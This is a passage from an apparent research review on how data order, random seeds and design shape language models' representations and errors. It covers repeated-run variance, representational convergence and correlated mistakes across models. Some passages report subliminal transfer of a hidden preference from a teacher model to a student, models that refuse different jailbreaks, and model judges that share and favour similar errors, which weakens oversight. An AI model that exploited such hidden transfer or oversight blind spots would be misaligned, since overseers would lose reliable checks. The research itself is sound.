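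*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights and added text that portrayed AI systems behaving well. Adding this text only in the last 10% of pretraining produced most of the improvement in the models' own behaviour.

The effects of early data may not show until a model learns something else. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models trained on web text, then on a music dataset, then on instructions. For some models, the first stage also included a little of the music data. Models with and without this early exposure did about equally well on music after the second stage, but after the third, those with it had often kept much more of what they had learned. The comparison changes what the first stage contained as well as when the music data came, so it is not a pure test of order. But it shows that models with similar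 scores can differ in how easily later training makes them forget.

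## Language models trained again with a new shuffle

A curriculum deliberately changes the order of training, but most of the order in pretraining comes from a random shuffle. To find out whether another shuffle would have produced a different model, researchers train the same model several times on the same data and compare the results. Because the data and training recipe are the same in every run, they probably explain what the runs have in common but can't explain the differences.

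One seed usually sets both the starting weights and the shuffle, so it is often unclear which of them made two runs differ. Sometimes a seed controls less than researchers intend. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, a new seed changed the starting weights but not the shuffle, so the variation between runs is not evidence about the effect of order.

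To isolate the effect of order, researchers need runs that start from the same weights and differ only in the shuffle. They also need repeated runs with the same shuffle, because even those can differ. Chips that work in parallel may add the same numbers in a different sequence each time, and rounding makes the total depend on the sequence. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 1,000 if it adds 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right, because it rounds 1,004 down both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010, because it rounds 1,008 up.

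### Ten seeds at five sizes

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, the family of research models that Elgaar and Amiri used to test curricula. It added nine training runs to the existing one at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each run processed 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps.

A new seed changed the starting weights, the shuffle and the training examples themselves. The software shuffled whole documents, joined them end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length. A news story might therefore share a sequence with a recipe in one run and with a court ruling in another. The runs had the same data only in the sense that they used the same documents.

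Runs of the same model size mostly developed alike. Their answers became better than guessing around step 1,000. By about step 10,000, probes could extract nearly as much information about grammar and meaning from their representations as they ever would. Van der Wal and colleagues also divided each run into phases, using the same statistical method as Elgaar and Amiri. At most sizes, the phases changed at about the same steps whatever the seed. By these measures, the runs learned similar amounts at similar times, but the probes did not test whether different runs arranged the information in the same way.

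Two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in loss during training and finished with lower accuracy than the other eight. Their weights had started to develop differently long before their scores fell, but this gave little useful warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 steps of a run to predict its final score reliably. The cause could have been the starting weights, the shuffle or the combination of the two.

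Similar scores can hide different answers, so van der Wal and colleagues also measured agreement on individual questions. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each and give the same answer to 70. If both choose each option equally often, they would agree on 25 by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

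Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run with the run from seed 0 on two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and SciQ. Agreement, measured by kappa, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there. With four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give different answers to about 37% of the questions. The researchers suspect that all the models at first favoured the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably did not reflect shared knowledge.

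Kappa is based only on the final choice, though. These small models are often unsure, and a slight change in probability can switch the choice between two nearly tied options.

### Runs that part and come back together

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the models' full probabilities instead. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two models P and Q is

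KL(P, Q) = sum over all possible next tokens of P(token) × log(P(token) / Q(token))

The divergence is zero if the models give every token the same probability. Suppose there are only two possible next words. If one model gives them 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.001 bits, even though the models differ on which word is most likely. If one gives them 60% and 40% and the other gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.45 bits, even though the same word is most likely in both.

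Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size and measured the average divergence between runs on 4,662 tokens of text held back from training. It went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, all the models gave every token nearly the same probability, as they had at the start.
- By about step 256, they had become much more alike, because they had all learned how common each token is and were mostly ignoring the context.
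- Between steps 256 and 2,000, they moved sharply apart as they began to use the context.
- After that, they slowly became more alike again.

The loss fell throughout, even while the models were diverging. Similarly, two hikers who start together but take different paths to the same town can move farther apart while both get closer to it.

Larger models converged again faster. The smallest hardly did, and ended about as far apart as they had been before training. The last two phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT, an older kind of language model. All the models had at most 410 million weights, so these results can't show how closely much larger ones would agree.

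Agreement also depended on the kind of word. Runs agreed early and closely on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they disagreed more at the end of training than at the start. Training data contains few examples of each rare word, so runs can differ more on them. Average agreement on ordinary text may therefore overstate agreement about less familiar subjects.

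This could also help explain why the divergence kept shrinking late in training while kappa stayed near 0.5. Common words make up much of ordinary text, but the answer to a science question often depends on less common ones. Small changes in probability also affect the divergence even when they don't change any answers.

### Changing only the order

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, used separate seeds for the starting weights and the order of the text. Under each condition, they trained five models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of web text, going through the text 16 times in the same shuffled order. Their training software was deterministic, so rounding should not have added any variation.

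| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Order only | 0.0072 |
| Starting weights only | 0.0076 |
| Both | 0.0082 |

If order and starting weights had separate effects that added up, changing both would give a standard deviation of √(0.0072² + 0.0076²) = 0.0105. The measured value is lower, which suggests that either change alone produces nearly all the variation. But a standard deviation based on five runs is typically off by about a third, so these figures don't rule out separate effects.

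Even with more runs, figures like these could not show that order has an effect of its own. If language-model training amplifies tiny differences, as Kwok and colleagues found in small image networks, then a new shuffle, new starting weights or a rounding error would each produce another random outcome from the same range. The spread measures the width of that range, whichever change produced the outcomes.

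Earlier studies disagree about whether starting weights or data order matters more. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes two that found that starting weights affected predictions more and one that found that order did. A fourth, by Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen, found that changing one bit of one starting weight caused as much disagreement as changing everything. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depended on how long training lasted. An earlier experiment cited by Das and colleagues found that both factors add to the variation when BERT is fine-tuned.

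A small spread in loss does not mean that the models make the same predictions. Kim and colleagues also averaged several models' predictions, and the improvement from averaging measures how much the models differ. For two models, their method multiplies the two probabilities for each word, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, the results add up to

Z = sum over all possible next words of √(P(word) × Q(word))

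Z is 1 if the models agree exactly and less than 1 otherwise. The combined model's loss is the average of the two models' losses minus log(1/Z), so combining them helps more when they disagree more. Suppose one model gives two possible words probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the other gives them 60% and 40%. Then Z is 0.735 + 0.2 = 0.935, and the combined model's loss is 0.067 lower than the average (using natural logarithms), whichever word comes next.

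The paper's fitted curve gives a single model with 300 million weights a loss of about 3.60. Combining three such models brought the loss below 3.43, an improvement of at least 0.17, or about twenty times the spread in loss between runs. The runs had almost the same loss but gave clearly different probabilities. Combining models that differed only in the order of their training data gave most of this improvement, and somewhat more than combining models that differed only in their starting weights.

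A new shuffle is enough to change what a language model predicts, even when it starts from the same weights. However, these models trained on only 200 million tokens, so they could differ more than models trained on the far larger amounts of text used in ordinary pretraining.

### A mislabelled comparison

In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) estimated how far each training example moved a model's weights towards their final values. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and science and technology contributed relatively more later. This pattern was broadly the same across seeds, but varied slightly more between models labelled as having different training orders than between those labelled as having different starting weights. Nishida and colleagues concluded that order may have a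 somewhat larger effect than starting weights.

Nishida and colleagues used models from the PolyPythias collection, which includes versions meant to vary one factor at a time. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the models labelled as having different starting weights actually had the same ones. Nishida and colleagues were therefore probably comparing reshuffled runs with repeats of a single run. If so, their result suggests that a new shuffle changes this pattern slightly more than repeating a run does, but it can't show whether order matters more than starting weights.

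Tang and colleagues trained two new models with the original data order but different starting weights. They used the models to study subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a preference from another through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model that has learned to prefer an animal, such as dogs, generates lists of numbers. A "student" model trains on those numbers, and its preference for dogs may rise. According to an earlier theory, this transfer depends on the teacher and student sharing starting weights.

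The table covers models with 160 million weights. It gives the share of students whose preference rose above that of every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The last column covers only the students that exceeded every control, and gives their median increase in the probability of naming the animal, compared with a matched control.

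| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training run | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

By this measure, models with the same starting weights had more in common than models with the same data order. Models that shared only the data order were little more alike than models that shared neither. The comparison is rough, because Tang and colleagues designed the experiment to test whether preferences could pass between models at all, and only two models had the original order with new starting weights. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its numbers, even sharing the whole run gave no consistent advantage. Still, the results don't suggest that data order matters more than starting weights.

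Repeated runs also differ in behaviour. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that the requests a model refused varied far more with the training run than with the data recipe. Sharing only the data order did not detectably increase agreement between models, and repeating a run from the same seed increased it only a little. Two models can therefore refuse different requests even when their data came in the same order.

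### Noise in the test or a real difference

When repeated training runs get different test scores, the highest-scoring run may be better, or the test images may happen to suit it. Jordan argues that in ordinary image training the differences are mostly due to the choice of test images. Jordan trained 60,000 small networks with different seeds on the CIFAR-10 photographs, then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second.

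The networks' errors on different images were nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks recognised one image and 60.7% recognised another. If these successes were independent, 22.0% of the networks (0.362 × 0.607) would have recognised both, and 21.8% did. Jordan calculated that independent errors alone would give the test scores a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and it was 0.149. The small excess implies that the networks' true accuracy, over an endless supply of similar images, varied by only about 0.033 points.

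The networks were almost equally accurate, but they did not give the same answers. Jordan explains the disagreement using calibration. If the runs are calibrated, then among images that 30% of runs call a cat, about 30% really are cats. Jordan's paper includes a proof, originally by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, that two calibrated runs disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. These networks were wrong on 5.6% of images, so any two should disagree on about the same share.

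Networks that disagree in this way could still have the same world-model. They might have learned the same general rules and differ only on borderline cases. If the rules themselves differed, a network would succeed or fail on many related inputs together.

Suppose every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass. A network could do equally well on similar photographs by learning to recognise either the animal or the grass. Suppose many such networks are then tested on 10,000 photographs of cows on beaches. If half of the networks rely on the animal and always succeed, while the other half rely on the grass and always fail, the average score is 50% and the standard deviation between networks is 50 points. If each network instead guesses on every photograph, with a 50% chance of being right, the average is still 50%, but the standard deviation is only 0.5 points. Two networks picked at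 random disagree on half of the photographs on average in both cases, so telling networks that learned different rules from networks that guess requires the spread of their scores as well as their rate of disagreement.

Jordan proved that, in general, the variance in true accuracy equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen inputs. Covariance measures how much two things tend to happen together, so it is close to zero when errors are independent and large when runs fail on whole groups of inputs.

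Alexander D'Amour and colleagues studied cases like the cow photographs, which they called "underspecification". The training data and procedure do not determine which of many equally accurate models training will produce, and those models may behave differently on new kinds of input. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed in 2020 that copies of BERT fine-tuned with different seeds generalised differently to sentences unlike those in training.

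Jordan's results agree with theirs on this point. Among 1,000 networks trained on the ImageNet photographs, true accuracy varied by about 0.034 points on photographs similar to the training set but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. The cause of this difference is unknown. Variation was also large when training was unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and true accuracy varied by 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Jordan agrees that runs can really differ, but argues that the spread of scores on an ordinary test exaggerates how much.

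Tests of social bias are harder to interpret. Chang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which measured bias changed with the pretraining seed. The PolyPythias models also varied widely on tests of gender bias, but van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small or poorly designed tests. Jordan's method of splitting a test could help show whether the differences are real. They are if the models that seem most biased on one half of the questions also seem most biased on the other half.

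Larger language models still vary between runs on some tests. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs of a model with 3 billion weights, each with new starting weights and a new data order. Their average scores on a group of standard tests were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones, the scores spanned 1.6 points.

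That is more variation than independent errors could easily explain, since they would give a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points on BLiMP's 67,000 pairs of sentences. BLiMP tests each grammatical rule with many similar sentences, so the runs may have learned some of the rules to different degrees.

The variation was large enough to change the result of the experiment, which tested whether it helps to train a model on artificial strings of symbols before ordinary text. On BLiMP, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, depending on the seed. Because each seed changed both the starting weights and the order, it is unknown how much of this variation came from the order.

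## Whether separately built models share internal representations

Separately built models differ much more than repeated runs of one recipe, because their developers choose different designs, sizes, data and training orders. If their representations are still alike, training order can't matter much for whatever they share.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that separately built networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. They proposed that these representations are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, training data are the shadows, and more capable models recover more of the reality that produced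 them.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect models' representations to converge. A model that has to do more tasks has fewer ways to succeed at all of them. Many representations can separate cats from dogs, but far fewer also work for naming breeds, judging distances and answering questions. Larger models can also get closer to the best solution, whereas two small ones may reach different approximations of it. Finally, training favours simple solutions over the many complicated ways a large network could fit the same data.

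Training order can have a lasting effect only if a learner could arrive at more than one solution. If fewer solutions are available to more capable models, order should matter less as capability grows.

Some earlier results fit this reasoning. In the smallest-weight solutions for Braun and colleagues' linear networks, the data determined how similar the representations of any two inputs were. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models became similar to one another again faster than small ones did. Natural latents offer another reason why different learners might settle on the same concepts.

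Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which some learners provably converge. Events happen one after another, and each event has exactly one picture and one description. A contrastive learner trains by judging whether two observations occurred close together. In its best representation, the similarity of two observations equals, apart from a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

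PMI(a, b) = log [P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Suppose gulls appear 10% of the time and the sea 20%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together 2% of the time. If they appear together 8% of the time, four times as often, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 4, or about 1.4. A learner that sees pictures and one that reads descriptions are observing the same events, so they arrive at the same similarities. To test this on real data, Huh and colleagues compared which colours occur together in photographs with representations of colour words learned from text. Both gave roughly the same layout of colours, which also resembled human perception.

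The proof fails if observations omit information, as nearly all do. For example, words can't fully describe a solar eclipse, and a picture can't express a belief in free speech. In such cases, Huh and colleagues expect models' representations to match only as far as their inputs carry the same information.

Philosophers have questioned what the models would be converging on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) distinguishes two readings of the hypothesis. On the modest reading, models come to share statistical patterns; on the stronger one, they recover the structure of reality. The paper argues that the stronger reading is not yet justified. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align, but argues that they can't converge to a statistical model of reality because such a model is not a representation. The modest reading is enough for comparing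 learners, since two models can share a world-model even if it is wrong.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues mainly measured mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input and each of the two networks, they listed the k other inputs that the network represents most similarly to it. The score is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all inputs. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia and the language model the pictures' captions.

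Suppose two networks each have a single unit, with these activities for six inputs:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Lorry | Rose | Tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Second network | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

In both networks, the cat and dog are nearest neighbours, as are the car and lorry, and the rose and tulip, so the overlap with k = 1 is 1. But the animals and vehicles have swapped places, so the wider arrangement differs and CKA is only 0.25. With k = 2, the overlap falls to 0.5 because the networks share only one of each input's two nearest neighbours.

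The overlap also ignores exact distances. If the second network's activity for the tulip were 25 instead of 21, the tulip and rose would still be nearest neighbours and the overlap with k = 1 would still be 1.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. They also found that the better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours matched those of vision models. The highest score between a vision model and a language model was 0.16, which means that a picture and its caption had on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours in common, compared with about 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a sign of major differences.

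The results depended on the choice of measure from the start. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend with CKA.

### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger, Wen and Brbić, argues that some of the apparent convergence comes from how similarity is measured. CKA overstates similarity when inputs are few, and the error grows with the number of units. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more likely to be high by chance. More capable models tend to be wider and deeper, so their scores could rise even if their representations were no more alike.

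To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture had a random one, then found the best match between layers again. They repeated this many times and took as their threshold a score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. The corrected score is

calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the original score is below the threshold.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned pictures. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. When each input's k nearest neighbours are compared among n inputs, the chance level of overlap is k/(n − 1), regardless of the network's width. They concluded that models converge on which inputs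 are neighbours, but found little evidence that they converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration may have removed the trend. CKA's chance level varies between layers, and the pair of layers with the highest chance level tends to set the threshold for the best match. If that level rises quickly enough with model size, calibration can reverse a ranking. For example, if a small model scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.2 and a large one scores 0.6 with a threshold of 0.4, their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.33, so the small model ranks higher after calibration.

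Shi and colleagues tested four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

With a fixed layer instead, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. It also made little difference to a version of CKA whose chance level is zero at every layer.

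This evidence also leaves open whether the overall (global) arrangement of representations converges as models grow. Two of the families have only three sizes, and three models fall into perfect order by chance one time in six. Shi and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best match reversed the trend for LLaMA-1. Normalising the activity differently reversed the BLOOMZ trends at a fixed layer for both CKA and neighbour overlap.

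### Structure and distance

Unlike neighbour overlap, CKA covers all the inputs, not only close neighbours, and depends on how similar inputs are, not just on which are most similar. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) try to separate these two differences.

They needed a global measure that ignores exact distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. The score is the fraction of links that two networks' trees share. In the example above, the first network's tree runs cat–dog–car–lorry–rose–tulip and the second's runs car–lorry–cat–dog–rose–tulip. The trees share three of their five links, so the score is 0.6.

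You et al. calculated this score for 204 vision–language pairs, using the same calibration as Gröger et al. Every pair scored above chance, and scores generally rose with model size. They concluded that models converge on global structure as well as local neighbourhoods.

They then made both measures sensitive to distance, by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight:

weight = (smaller distance / larger distance)^(1/τ)

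One distance comes from each network, after adjusting for overall scale. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances are 9 and 10, the weight is 0.9 at τ = 1, 0.35 at τ = 0.1, and 0.00003 at τ = 0.01.

| τ | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Much of this fall is inevitable, since the strictest tests give almost no credit for distances that differ by 10%. At τ = 1, the weight is the ratio of the two distances, so the first row suggests that distances between shared neighbours typically differ by around 15%. The tendency for larger models to score higher also weakened as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the fall itself. Models seem to converge more on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

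The evidence for global structure is weaker than it looks because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, all three shared links join nearest neighbours, and the trees differ in both links between groups. In real vision–language pairs, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the shared links. The models also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this overlap grows with model size.

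Bangachev and colleagues explain how models could share neighbours but not distances. Suppose every model represents an input as a sum of attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "pet". A cat shares more attributes with a dog than with a tulip, so cats and dogs are neighbours in any model that has learned these attributes well. But models can weight the attributes differently, which changes the distances. Limited data also adds errors. They found that models agreed more about common words than rare ones, and Fehlauer and colleagues found the same with repeated runs.

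In an idealised setting, Shi and colleagues also proved that two learners with different training objectives can rank all distances in the same order but give them different relative sizes. Squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 in one learner could be 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96 in the other. But this does not seem to be the main difference between real vision and language models, because allowing for such distortions explained almost none of the mismatch left after simple rescaling.

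### Finer distinctions

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of candidate inputs. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept k at 10 but increased the number of candidates from 1,024 to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

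Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the stricter test. Ten neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items, but less than a millionth of a collection of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues themselves found that the overlap stays stable if k, the number of neighbours compared, is always 1% of the collection. Both results fit the view that vision and language models share broad groupings but organise the details differently.

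The trend with capability may also have levelled off. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the original trend did not continue in recent models when capability was measured by reasoning and knowledge tests, but partly continued when it was measured by tests of text prediction and common sense.

Models that take the same kind of input agree much more closely. In the larger collections, the overlap between two language models or two vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62. In another test, six language models read captions of photographs and ranked the distances within each category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Comparisons between models with the same kind of input are more relevant to two systems trained on the same data than comparisons between pictures and text.

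Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) came closer to keeping the data the same in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*. In each of five simulated environments, they trained networks of the same design to predict how a scene would change after an action. The networks differed in their image encoder, an already trained network that turns pictures into activity. Those with three kinds of transformer encoder mostly came to share more neighbours over ten epochs, but one with a ResNet encoder, an older design, remained different from the others. Sharing an environment and task therefore did not guarantee convergence. However, the training targets were not quite the same, because each network predicted its own encoder's output.

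### Shared representations and shared reasoning

Models might represent a problem similarly but solve it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Most of the results come from the 14 smaller models.

The researchers divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. The models seemed to encode the problems similarly but compute their answers differently.

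The models' representations were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways. This explanation would fit Huh and colleagues' argument that demanding tasks have fewer solutions, but Usama and Chang proposed it only after seeing the results.

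Even information that models share may have little effect on their answers. Probes trained to predict whether one model's answers were right were 66% accurate on other models, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probes relied on changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in a broader one. The method removes only linearly encoded information, so it may have missed some of what the models used.

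Surprisingly, untrained models, with their random starting weights, had a higher average CKA than trained models (0.864 compared with 0.612). If CKA measured only shared knowledge, untrained models would score close to zero. Inflation may explain part of their high CKA, since models of this size usually have more units in a layer than there were problems. But neighbour overlap was also higher in untrained models (0.592 compared with 0.435), and both were far above the chance level of about 0.006. Untrained models therefore group the problems in similar ways, probably because even random weights turn similarly worded problems into similar activity.

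Shuffling the inputs tests only whether two networks' representations are related at all. To test whether the relation comes from anything the networks learned, researchers also need to compare untrained networks of the same designs.

It is less clear that training made the models less alike. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.944 for middle layers and 0.917 for deep layers, both higher than the untrained average. These figures are hard to reconcile with 0.274 after the decision point, so the comparison may depend heavily on which layers are averaged.

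### What this can say about order

Separately built models differ in data, size and design as well as in training order. Their representations still agree on broad groupings such as animals and vehicles, so order probably matters little for those groupings. Disagreements between their representations are not evidence of order-dependence, because any of the other differences could have caused them.

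The agreement also covers only a narrow range of orders. Most developers shuffle their pretraining data, so separately built models could converge with one another but not with a model trained in an unusual order. For example, small networks trained on Strittmatter and colleagues' "bad" sequence stayed at chance performance. Huh and colleagues note that developers also have similar preferences and use similar hardware, which could make their models alike regardless of the data.

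Shi and colleagues compared four pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds. They measured neighbour overlap with k = 10 on collections of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the collection reduced the overlap by about a third for vision–language pairs and about 14% for pairs of vision models, but by less than 1% for the Pythia pairs. The Pythia models' representations therefore matched about as well on fine distinctions as on coarse ones, which suggests that changing the starting weights and data order affects representations differently from changing the kind of input. However, the small decline doesn't show that the overlap was high, and four pairs are a small sample.

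Shi and colleagues also trained linear autoencoders, simple networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. With plain gradient descent, no pair of networks with different starting weights met the researchers' standard for agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA, even with unlimited data. Pairs trained with weight decay or small starting weights agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The reason is the same as in the earlier example of a network with two weights in a row.

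In small image networks, runs trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours with or without weight decay, but their distances differed more without it. The training method can therefore determine whether two runs agree on distances as well as on neighbours, though the experiment did not vary order separately.

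## Whether capable systems agree in what they say and do

Models with different representations can still give the same answers, so researchers test agreement in behaviour separately. Agreement on right answers is weak evidence of a shared world-model, because two models that know the capital of France will agree on it however they learned it. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, because a question usually has more than one wrong answer.

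### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' mistakes on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the other, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

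Random choice is a weak baseline for judging whether models agree on wrong answers, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one option attracts 70% of wrong answers and two others attract 15% each, two models with nothing else in common will choose the same wrong option about 54% of the time when both are wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because that option was attractive.

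Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Perhaps accurate models miss only the hardest questions, which may have the most tempting wrong options. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) looked into this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a score called CAPA.

CAPA has the same form as the kappa score that van der Wal and colleagues applied to repeated runs, but its chance level depends on the models' accuracy. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and they would choose the same wrong option 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they agree on 74% of questions, CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.25. The full version uses the probability each model gives to every option,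 not just its top choice.

Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models with models of similar accuracy from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy, so the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty does not explain the trend.

Shared mistakes matter because developers increasingly use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. Adding judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of nine model judges was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be equally useful is

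9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Correlations between pairs of models also don't always show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models each get two of four questions wrong. The first misses questions 1 and 2, the second misses 1 and 3, and the third misses 1 and 4. Every pair shares one error, and all three fail on question 1. If the third model instead misses 2 and 3, every pair still shares one error, but the three never all miss the same question.

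Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed the same 17 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and any mistake in the answer key would cause correct answers to be marked wrong for every model.

Choosing a checker from another developer may not help much either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

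rate of false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept the same false claim about 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, but lowering each model's error rate to 15% while the correlation stays at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues used linear probes to read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, false agreement rose slightly. Errors in the probes' readings were at least as correlated as errors in the models' written answers, so the similarity extends beyond what the models write.

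### Similar answers without a right answer

Models also give similar answers to requests that have many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as to write a metaphor about time. They measured similarity using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Answers to the same request from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers.

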